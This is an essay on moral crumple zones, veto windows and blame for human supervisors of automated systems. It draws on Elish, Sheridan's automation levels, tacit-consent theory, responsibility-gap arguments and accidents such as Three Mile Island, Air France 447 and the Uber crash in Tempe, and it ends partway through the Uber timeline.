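# Moral crumple zones: blame, veto windows and the human supervisors of automated systems

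## What a moral crumple zone is and how veto windows work

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in 2016. Her main examples included pilots, nuclear plant operators and drivers of partly automated cars. A veto window gives a human a short time to object before an automated system acts, and the system goes ahead if nobody does. A sharper version of the worry about moral crumple zones is that this chance to object changes little about what the system does and mainly determines who takes the blame afterwards.

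In an invented example, software that manages a regional power grid is about to disconnect an overloaded line at ten past three in the morning. A message in the control room says that the line will go dead in ten seconds unless the operator presses Stop. The operator is alone on the shift and busy with another alarm, and would need several minutes to look up which buildings the line feeds. After ten seconds, the software cuts the line and writes "no objection" in its log. One of the buildings is a nursing home whose backup generator fails to start, and a resident who depends on an electric oxygen machine is seriously injured. A week later, an investigator opens the log, which shows when the warning appeared and that the operator did nothing.

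Every entry in that log is accurate, but the log is a poor guide to what the operator could have done. The ten seconds are a veto window, the time a human has to stop an automated action before the system carries it out. The operator is a nominal supervisor, someone who is formally in charge but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

### Elish's concept and its limits

Elish came to the idea by studying aircraft. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) traced the technical, social and legal history of autopilots and cruise control, and found that responsibility stayed with humans even as automation took over more of what they did. Elish (2016) named the pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a working paper posted that April. In the journal version, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility "may be misattributed to a human actor who had limited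 control" over an automated system.

Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a collision, which protects the driver by absorbing the force. Elish argues that the human in an automated system plays a similar role, protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame when the system fails.

Calling blame "misattributed" is a judgment that relies on what philosophers call the control condition, the principle that people deserve blame only for what they could have influenced. To show that a particular operator was a crumple zone, one has to establish how much control the operator had, how much blame followed, and that the blame was more than that control warranted. Some people blamed after accidents deserve it. "Limited control" is also a matter of degree, and an operator with a small share of the control may well deserve a small share of the blame.

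The older phrase "liability sponge" partly overlaps in meaning with "moral crumple zone." The abstract of Elish's 2016 conference talk, in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, uses the two almost interchangeably. Both describe a person who absorbs liability, but "moral crumple zone" also conveys that the person protects something by doing so.

In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), written for general readers, Elish says the metaphor is meant to describe something more systematic than scapegoating. Scapegoating usually requires somebody to pick a victim, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, because of how designers and regulators have divided up the system.

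Autopilot certification is the clearest example. Under the American standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the plane crashes anyway, the autopilot has still met its standard. No certificate covers the interaction between the autopilot and the pilot, even if that interaction is what failed, so the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned.

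Engineers call this transfer of control from machine to human a handoff. After a handoff the human has to fly the plane, whereas during a veto window the machine keeps control and proceeds by itself. But the reasoning about blame is almost the same. The grid software gave the operator the ten seconds it was supposed to, so on paper it worked correctly.

Elish's 2019 article rests on a few famous accidents, chiefly the Three Mile Island meltdown and the crash of Air France Flight 447, with a shorter discussion of self-driving cars that includes a fatal Uber crash. Elish chose these cases to draw attention to a dynamic, which is a reasonable use of case studies, but they cannot show how common the dynamic is. Some retellings make the claim broader. MIT Technology Review, for instance, summarized the finding as a general pattern in which humans with limited control over highly automated systems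 still bear most of the blame. Elish also focuses on public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, and sets aside theories of legal liability, but suspects that perceptions influence the law through press coverage and official accident reports. People who believe an accident was their own fault may also never use their legal rights.

Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed a particular series of incorrect commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't. The technician then gave the dose again. Although the technician's keystrokes had triggered the failure, the press blamed the computer and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

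Elish gives two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. First, the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already attributed the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that crumple zones tend to form in the first days after a well-publicized accident, when little is known. Second, apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

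If that second reason is correct, a warning that is too short to act on may leave an operator more exposed to blame than no warning at all. During a veto window, the system displays what is about to happen. The grid operator therefore cannot say, as a Therac-25 technician could, that there was no sign of trouble, because the sign was on the screen for ten seconds. Elish does not make this argument, but experiments can check whether people assign blame this way.

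None of this makes Elish an opponent of automation. The same article accepts that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall.

### Approve-first and execute-unless-vetoed

If the human does nothing, a system with an approve-first default waits, while one with an execute-unless-vetoed default acts. The distinction goes back at least to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. It set out ten levels of automation, which Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reprint in full in *Human control of AI systems* (2024). At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or picks one, and the human decides whether to act on it. From level 8 upward the computer does the whole job and reports back only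 on request, or only what it decides to report. The two defaults are adjacent levels in the middle of the scale.

Most people know the scale from a shorter list that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) compared that list with the original and complained that much of the detail had been lost through repeated use of the short version. The wording of level 6 matters most for veto windows.

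| Level | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | The shorter list, 2000 | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Computer selects an action and implements it if the human approves | Computer executes its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it" | Computer allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The action goes ahead |
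| 7 | Computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did | Computer executes automatically, then informs the human | The action has already happened |

The 1978 phrase "plenty of time" and the 2000 phrase "a restricted time" are close to opposites. Read literally, the 1978 wording means that a system was not at level 6 if the human did not have enough time to stop the action. It was closer to level 7, except that the human was told slightly earlier. The 2000 wording has no such condition, so a window of half a second qualifies as well as a window of an hour. The grid software meets the 2000 description but not the 1978 one.

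Even the original 1978 report included no step for stopping an action in its breakdown of level 6. As Johnson and colleagues point out, the report broke each level down into separate steps for the human and the computer, such as requesting options, approving an action and starting it. To stop an action in time, the human must be watching and assessing while the computer works, and must have a way to stop it.

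The scale was never a safety standard, so it would be unfair to make too much of this. Its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step," and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. But that limitation matters in a control room, because the level doesn't show how many other decisions are waiting for the same operator. A ten-second window leaves much less time for each decision when three windows are open at once. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a separate objection, that a single scale implies more automation has to mean less human control, when a designer could aim for a high degree of both.

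A robot experiment shows how small the technical difference between the defaults can be. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot in two versions. In both versions, the interface beeped after each action and gave the person ten seconds to choose the next one. If the person did nothing, one version carried out the next step of its own plan, while the other kept waiting. Distracted people had therefore in effect delegated a decision to the first version, but had only lost time with the second.

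Some systems let the user object only after the system has acted. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes three versions of a system that recognizes a medicine and records that someone took it. The first records nothing until the user confirms. The second records the event without confirmation and then offers an undo button, and the third handles routine recognition and recording with minimal user involvement. An undo button suits a medication record because deleting a mistaken entry repairs most of the damage if the user notices soon enough. It would not have helped the nursing home resident, because when harm is irreversible, an objection is useful only before the action.

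Engineers and policymakers often say that an approve-first system has a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and that a veto window has a human on the loop, who watches and may intervene. Usage varies. *A design space for automated material handling vehicles*, for example, uses "in-the-loop" for people who operate a vehicle manually and "on-the-loop" for those who supervise whole fleets remotely.

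Being in the loop does not guarantee control either. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* notes that a person who only clicks "OK" can satisfy the principle. Someone who approves two hundred actions an hour without reading them has no more control than the grid operator, and leaves behind a log full of explicit approvals. The defaults do differ when the human is asleep, overloaded or out of the room, because an approve-first system stops and an execute-unless-vetoed system goes ahead. Stopping can also be dangerous if the overloaded line then catches fire, and this is the main reason to choose execute-unless-vetoed.

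### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about blame easily go wrong because "responsible" has at least four meanings, and the grid operator is responsible in some senses and perhaps not in others.

Being causally responsible means having brought the harm about. The software cut the line, but the harm also depended on the operator not pressing Stop, the faulty generator, and someone else's decision months earlier to set the window at ten seconds. A person can also be responsible because of their role. The operator was on shift and in charge of the grid, regardless of what happened that night. A third sense is deserving blame, which depends on what the operator knew and could have done. Having only ten seconds to act counts heavily in the operator's favor here. Finally, being responsible can mean owing compensation or facing punishment. An employer can owe compensation without having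 done anything blameworthy.

American aviation rules show how the role sense can slide into the others. The regulation Elish quotes makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. That is a reasonable job description, since somebody has to make the final decisions in a cockpit. But Elish reports that courts have consistently treated this authority as settling liability too, although much of the control has moved to software.

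Carmakers similarly infer liability from the driver's role. According to Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, they claim that because driver assistance systems require constant human oversight, the driver is fully responsible when the system fails. Robertson thinks this conclusion is probably wrong, both about current American law and about what the law should be, partly because the manufacturers' marketing encouraged drivers to trust the automation.

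The levels of automation don't help to assign blame. Tsamados and colleagues endorse the criticism that the scale ignores moral responsibility altogether. An investigator could use it to classify the grid software as level 6, but would still have to decide separately how much blame the operator deserves.

### Three answers

One view is that veto windows mostly allocate blame, making a person responsible for the machine's decision while changing the decision little. A commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology gives a reason to expect this. Supervisors' attention drifts when an automated system usually works, so the law ends up requiring them to intervene when they are least able to. If this view is right, supervisors will rarely change what a system does, even when it is wrong, and people will blame them anyway. A low number of vetoes isn't enough to prove this, because a system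 that rarely errs would produce few vetoes even under excellent supervision. The evidence has to come from cases where somebody ought to have objected.

Another answer is that veto windows give real control, which the threat of blame strengthens. People who expect to answer for an outcome may watch more closely and object sooner. Elon Musk seems to have had something like this in mind in 2015 when he insisted, in remarks Elish quotes, that Tesla's steering software was no excuse for "abdicating responsibility" and that drivers had to stay engaged. This claim about behavior can be wrong in two ways. Supervisors might be unable to catch the machine's errors in the time they have, and fear of blame will not give more time to an operator who needs several minutes and has ten seconds. Or they might be able to catch the errors but do no better when they know they will be held accountable.

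The last answer is that a named human should answer for the system even where control is weak. Elish concedes part of this, calling it reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot be held accountable in ways that serve justice. Tsamados and colleagues report a related view, that certain decisions require a morally accountable party and that the system cannot be one. This position could hold even if veto windows proved useless for control, since it rests on what victims and the public are owed. Its defenders do need to specify what "answer for" involves, because explaining what happened is a much lighter burden than going to prison for it. They also need to explain why the named person should be the operator and not, for example, the manager who set the window at ten seconds.

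## When failing to object counts as approval

One argument against blaming a nominal supervisor for an outcome is that people deserve blame only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what was happening. A nominal supervisor lacks control, knowledge or both. An investigator could still easily read the "no objection" in the grid operator's log as approval, and conclude that the operator deserves blame for the resident's injury.

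The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises may not both be true of any particular supervisor, and the conclusion may rule out less than it seems to.

### Control and knowledge

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for a learning machine when neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. The paper starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose between suitable alternatives based on those facts.

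One of Matthias's examples is a NASA technician who steers a rover on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to get there, a sandstorm has obscured the view, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society would bear the cost as it does with other accidents that are no particular person's fault.

The technician was steering, so operating the controls is evidently not enough to have control. A person also needs to see what is going on and have enough time for a command to take effect. The grid operator's Stop button would have worked within the ten seconds, but the operator could not find out in that time whether to press it.

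The knowledge condition has to include "should have known." A nurse who gives the wrong drug without reading the label doesn't know it is the wrong drug, but is to blame for not knowing. The test is what a reasonably careful person in the same job could have found out. The grid operator could not have found out about the nursing home during the window. Whether the operator should already have known about it is harder to say, and depends on what the job involved before that night.

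The short argument is better stated as the claim that blame should not exceed what the person's control and knowledge warrant. It goes too far if it means that weak control always removes blame. Matthias writes that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility," so the operator may still bear some.

### Silence as consent

A defender of the log can reply that the operator did exercise control, by deciding to let the software go ahead. People do sometimes make decisions by keeping quiet. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) gives a careful account of when they do, revising a 1976 article. The book is about whether citizens have a moral duty to obey their governments, and one traditional answer is that they do because they have silently consented to obey.

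In Simmons's example, a chairman closes a board meeting by announcing that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance is mandatory. The chairman asks if there are any objections, and nobody speaks. The members have consented to the new time and now have an obligation to attend. Their consent is real and intentional, and "tacit" describes only how they express it.

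Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence as consent. People must be aware that their consent is at issue. They must have a reasonable period in which to object and know how to do it. They must be able to tell when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and it must not have extremely bad consequences for them.

A ten-second veto window does well on two of these conditions. A countdown shows exactly when the chance to object ends, whereas Simmons admits that the timing in his board meeting example is fairly loose. Pressing Stop is also easy. Simmons's example of dissent that is too difficult is a board that traditionally requires objectors to do a perfect back handspring.

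It is more doubtful whether the operator knew they were being asked for consent. An operator busy with another alarm may not have read the message. One who did read it may have thought the button was only for stopping the software if it obviously malfunctioned, and not realized they were being asked to approve each disconnection. Training could correct that misunderstanding, but operators could still miss a message while dealing with another alarm.

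The ten-second window is clearly too short for the grid operator, who needs several minutes to look up which buildings the line feeds. Board members can answer the chairman in a few seconds because they already know whether they are free on Tuesday. Ten seconds might also be plenty for a different decision, such as checking on camera whether anyone is standing under a closing gate. A reasonable period depends on what the person has to find out, so a company that sets the same window for every action will set the wrong length for some of them.

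The last consideration is what operators risk by objecting. Simmons thinks silence can still be consent when people are nervous of the chairman or afraid of losing a lift to the train station, but not when they face dismissal and imprisonment for objecting. By that standard, having to fill in a form after every stop would not matter much, but a rule that operators lose their jobs after a few mistaken stops probably would. Such a rule would also keep operators from pressing Stop whenever they are in doubt, which is the one sensible way to cope with a short window.

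For Simmons, silence is not a sign of consent if any one of the conditions is unmet. So the operator did not approve the disconnection, even though the log entry is accurate. Simmons makes an exception for people who confirm that they meant their silence as consent. An automatic log entry does not confirm this, but an operator could do so afterwards by admitting that they saw the message and chose not to object.

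Simmons uses these conditions against John Locke, who held that people consent to a government merely by owning land, lodging in a house or traveling on a highway in its territory. Simmons objects that this counts such acts as consent whatever the person intended. A log that records "no objection" whenever the operator is silent for ten seconds has the same fault. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, is more sympathetic to tacit consent and defines it as an absence of active dissent. By that definition, the operator consented. But Cíbik is writing about the legitimacy of political rule, which citizens have years to object to, and the definition is much less appealing when an operator has only ten seconds.

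Even if the operator's consent were valid, it would not prove everything a defender of the log needs to prove. Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a right to act in an area where normally only the person consenting is free to act. Board members can therefore give up their own Tuesday morning, but the operator has no such authority over the resident's safety.

People can also be to blame without consenting to anything. A lifeguard who spends the afternoon looking at a phone has not consented to a drowning, but has neglected a duty to watch. Although the operator's silence was not approval under Simmons's conditions, the operator may still be to blame, depending on what the operator could have known and done.

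### How much the default settles

A hypothetical example helps separate what a supervisor decides from what the default decides. A system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are bad. The supervisor reviews 28% of the actions in time, is equally likely to review good and bad ones, and recognizes half of the bad ones reviewed. The supervisor never mistakes a good action for a bad one. The supervisor therefore reviews 280 actions, including 14 bad ones, and recognizes seven of the 14.

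| Outcome | Execute-unless-vetoed | Approve-first |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions stopped, out of 50 | 7 (14%) | 43 (86%) |
| Bad actions carried out, out of 50 | 43 (86%) | 7 (14%) |
| Good actions carried out, out of 950 | 950 (100%) | 266 (28%) |
| Actions that nobody reviewed | 720 (72%) | 720 (72%) |

The supervisor does the same work in both columns, and the 280 reviewed actions turn out the same way. Under either default, 266 good actions and seven unrecognized bad ones go ahead, and the other seven bad ones do not. The columns differ only in the 720 actions that nobody reviewed, 36 of which are bad. All 720 go ahead under execute-unless-vetoed, and none do under approve-first.

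Better judgment would help only to a limited extent. Under execute-unless-vetoed, a supervisor who recognized every bad action they reviewed would still stop only 14 of the 50.

The supervisor's skill also doesn't affect which default is better. Approve-first prevents 36 more bad actions but also 684 more good ones, so it is better only if a bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as a good action does good. That threshold is the ratio of good actions to bad ones, which doesn't depend on the supervisor. Whoever chose the default decided what would happen to 720 actions, whether or not they thought of it that way.

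Yet the log would put the supervisor's name on 720 cases the supervisor never decided, each marked "no objection" under one default or "not approved" under the other. The log would appear to show an investigator a thousand human decisions when there were only 280. Also recording whether the supervisor had opened each file would help.

The veto was still useful, because it stopped seven bad actions, and that is a lot if each would have injured somebody. The supervisor was also nominal for only some of the actions. Of the 43 bad actions that went ahead under execute-unless-vetoed, the supervisor never saw 36. If nobody could have managed more than 280 reviews, the control condition rules out blame for those 36. The supervisor did look at the other seven, and may deserve blame for them if a careful person would have noticed the problem. If a diligent supervisor could have managed 600 reviews,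 some of the 36 are the supervisor's fault too.

So nominal supervisors lack control or knowledge by definition, but showing that someone was a nominal supervisor for a particular decision takes evidence about that decision. It takes experiments to find out how many actions real supervisors can review and how many errors they catch.

### Blame for taking the job

People blame drunk drivers for crashing, even though they may be incapable of steering by then, because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. Philosophers call it tracing when blame for something a person could not control rests on an earlier choice that the person did control. The grid operator took a job supervising software with ten-second windows, perhaps knowing that ten seconds was too short. If that was a free choice, the operator's lack of control at ten past three in the morning may be no excuse.

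Matthias describes an everyday version of this idea, in which people who use a machine according to its manual signal that they accept responsibility for what it does. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The grid software worked as designed, including the ten-second limit, so by that reasoning the operator is responsible. But Matthias says the manual shifts responsibility because it lets people handle the device predictably and according to their own decisions. People can't do that if the manual allows ten seconds for a decision that takes minutes.

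In the military version, an officer sends an autonomous weapon into battle. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reports that armed forces prefer to treat this like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison may hold if the weapon is only somewhat unpredictable, but that it fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be blamed for decisions that somebody or something else made.

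Where tracing works, it justifies blame, not just a duty to explain. But the earlier choice must also meet the control and knowledge conditions. The drunk driver knew that drinking makes crashes more likely and could have taken a taxi. Similarly, the operator must have known roughly what could go wrong and had an acceptable alternative to the job. An employer who argues that the operator accepted the veto windows by staying on without complaint is again treating silence as consent. In one of Simmons's examples, board members can dissent only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits, so their silence does not count as consent.

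Tracing also changes what the operator is blamed for. An operator who knew for months that the veto window was too short and told nobody is to blame for not reporting it. That is a real failing, but a less serious one than knowingly letting a resident come to harm.

Once blame can go back to earlier choices, there seems little reason to limit it to the operator's. The manager who set the window at ten seconds meets both conditions far better than the operator does, because the manager had months to think about it, could have timed how long it takes to look up a line, and had the authority to choose a longer window.

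### The responsibility gap

If the operator is not to blame, and the manager and the manufacturer took reasonable care, perhaps nobody is. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap and argues that learning machines will make such cases common. In one example, an office elevator that adapts to traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had adjusted its own settings in use. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society will have to face the gap.

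In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. Such systems are meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and if one were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Many veto windows have the same problem. Companies often automate decisions because people are too slow or too few to make them, and the same limits make it hard for people to supervise the automated decisions.

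Sparrow finds the gap intolerable in war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In a just war, he argues, it must be possible to hold someone fairly responsible for each death. This is the least that respect for an enemy requires, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were.

None of the candidates for blame is satisfactory. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commanding officer did not control the weapon's choice of target. The weapon itself cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

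Sparrow's argument does not justify blaming whichever supervisor is available on the grounds that somebody has to answer. Sparrow holds that the army should not deploy the weapon unless there is a person whom others can *justly* hold responsible. Sparrow considers naming the commanding officer anyway, but rejects this because it "risks a grave injustice."

Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a time, but combat is likely to become too fast for people to decide in time. Relying on a machine's information can raise the same problem. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the marking was wrong, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's.

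The relatives' claim to an explanation is the part of this argument most relevant to supervisors. The claim holds even if no one was at fault. It supports answerability, a duty to explain what happened and help put it right, but leaves open whether anyone deserves blame.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) reply to Sparrow that a person of high standing, such as a president or general, could close the gap. Before an army deploys autonomous weapons, that person would publicly accept responsibility for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to that of a ship's captain, who takes the blame for officers' misconduct as part of the job. They do not endorse the weapons themselves.

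Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that this arrangement comes close to scapegoating, since the commander need have no causal connection to the harm beyond the prior agreement. They think it is fair as long as commanders know that the machines may act immorally and are free to refuse. If somebody forces a commander to sign, the commander is not liable, and the person who forced them arguably is. Frontline soldiers could formally state that they do not accept responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens also expect the arrangement to make commanders more careful, and they say that if nobody is willing to sign, nobody should deploy the weapons.

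Almost none of this describes the grid operator, who has a junior job and no say in whether the company uses the software. An employment contract that made night-shift operators responsible for everything the software does would look much like a blank check, but it would not satisfy Champagne and Tonkens's conditions unless the operators understood the risk and could freely refuse. An executive who decides to buy the software and publicly vouches for it comes much closer.

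The signature also makes no difference to whether the signer deserves blame, although Champagne and Tonkens want it to make the signer open to blame and punishment. To blame people is to hold that they did something wrong without a good excuse. A commander who took every care and was unlucky did nothing wrong, even after signing a form, and a careless commander deserves blame with or without one.

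It can change what the signer owes. People take on duties by promising, and these can include a duty to explain themselves if something goes wrong. Kiener (2025) develops this idea in a book centred on what Kiener calls the Lorry Driver Paradox. The name recalls the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a driver who runs over a child through no fault of the driver's own. Kiener's solution is strict moral answerability, which, like strict liability in law, does not depend on fault, but which imposes a duty to answer rather than a penalty.

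According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, an answerable person owes a justification to those with the standing to ask for one, such as the people whom the system harmed. The person may reply that the decision was right, that it was wrong but excusable, or that preventing this kind of harm was never part of their role. If none of these replies is available, they may owe an apology. They can be blamed only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question.

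The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that answerability requires an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what one is doing. On this view, many supervisors would not even be answerable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes the chance to notice a reason at the moment of action from the earlier chance to take precautions against the type of harm involved. Taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against the harm, so people who had that earlier chance can be answerable even for an accident they could not have foreseen on the day.

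If this is right, the fact that ten seconds was too short does not by itself excuse the operator. But the operator could have done only modest things earlier, such as asking for a list of buildings with medical equipment. The manager could have required that list, lengthened the window or exempted certain lines. The operator still owes an honest account of what happened in the control room, but the resident's family may reasonably want most of their answers from the manager. Strict answerability supports the view that a named human should answer for a system even where control is weak, but it gives little reason to choose the person at the controls.

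### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how a system must be designed for humans to be in control of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate over autonomous weapons. They set two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the system must be designed so that any outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. "Tracing" here is a requirement on the system, unlike the tracing in the discussion of drunk drivers, which is a way of assigning blame.

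A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Baum and colleagues illustrate a failure to do this with a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The grid software presumably should treat a line that feeds a nursing home differently from one that feeds an empty warehouse. If it has no data about the buildings, it treats the two lines alike and fails to track the reason that matters most. A veto window fixes this only if the operator can supply the missing fact in time.

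Baum and colleagues read the tracing condition as requiring a human who understands what the system can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. This makes the condition harder to meet than it looks, because naming a human in the log is not enough. If it were, a company could obtain meaningful human control by giving a button to an employee who met neither requirement.

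Humans can also exercise this kind of control before the system acts. The grid software could be under better control with no veto window than it was with a ten-second one if it needed explicit approval to cut a line to a listed nursing home. Baum and colleagues work out this approach for AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, the reason is sensible, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and a leader who checked refusals one at a time would miss the pattern. Baum and colleagues propose that the leader set purposes, limits and priorities beforehand, along with conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, and then regularly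 inspect the results and revise the instructions.

They assign responsibility according to what went wrong. A leader who gave reasonable instructions and inspected the results conscientiously has to answer for harm that happens anyway, but does not deserve blame. A leader who wrote careless instructions or never looked at the results is open to blame. If the agent did not follow reasonable instructions because of how its provider built it, the provider has to answer for the harm. Several parties can be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity for them to divide. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* similarly argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap.

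Operators are also at risk when many people in a company are answerable, because the company can still put forward the most junior one. Baum and colleagues regard the order in which people must answer as a governance problem that institutions can solve. However, their account covers only a single person in charge of one or more agents, and does not extend to cases like the grid operator's, where an institution is in charge. They also concede that people could write instructions and inspect records as an empty ritual, which they call "oversight theatre." They do not count this as oversight, and they would delay using a system where genuine oversight is impossible.

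Other recent work places more of the responsibility on institutions. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, argues that any accountability gap from AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reach much the same conclusion about government offices. They call arrangements in which responsibility dissipates "ethics sinks" and trace them to decisions about how the technology and the institution are designed. This may go too far as a claim about blame, because an institution can choose carefully and still be unlucky. The claim is much harder to dispute for veto windows, because somebody chooses the default, the length of the window and the number of operators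 on a shift.

Schmitz and Bryson also describe a bargain in which civil servants have traditionally given up much of their discretion and followed the rules, and in return carried little or no blame for official decisions that comply with them. The grid operator has lost that discretion but isn't protected from blame. Schmitz and Bryson want institutions to keep human lines of accountability clear and just, and to ensure that people whose work AI supports can verify that it is working correctly. An operator with ten seconds for a check that takes several minutes cannot verify much. A company that took this requirement seriously would have to lengthen the window, supply the information beforehand, or stop recording the operator's silence as a decision.

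## What accident investigations show about control and blame

Accident investigators are often the only outsiders with the records to determine whether a particular supervisor had real control. Their reports usually establish what the supervisor could see and do, and how much time there was. Blame is harder to trace, because it also comes from newspapers, prosecutors and employers, and it can shift as the facts come out.

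### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On March 28, 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. According to Elish, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

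Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error." The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures." Later histories give more weight to the design of the control room, to managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and to lax regulation. Elish concludes that the operators became the plant's moral crumple zone in the eyes of many.

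Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But "limited control" is an odd description of people who could overrule an automatic safety system and did, in effect vetoing it when its response was correct. Their main problem was a lack of accurate information rather than a lack of time, since the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours. Whether they deserved blame therefore depends on whether careful operators could have worked out from their instruments, with many alarms going off at once, that a valve was stuck open. A stronger veto would have helped only if they had known when to use it.

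The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had control too. In June 2009, during a flight from Brazil to France, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up and held it up even after the plane had stalled, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

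Commentators have called the crash especially tragic because the pilots could easily have corrected the fatal error. Elish instead sees it as another case of pilots taking the blame for the failure of a complex system, in which computers stand between the pilot and the controls. The French investigators found that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low and sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the danger back. This finding supports Elish's reading and excuses some of the pilots' mistake, but probably not all of it, because they had several minutes and working controls.

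### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish's 2019 article opens with the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, now the standard modern example of a moral crumple zone. The official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains enough detail to check how well the example fits.

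On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was traveling at about 44 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the software and take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving normally | Looks down toward a phone |
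| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, never on a collision path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
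| 0.2 | Alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

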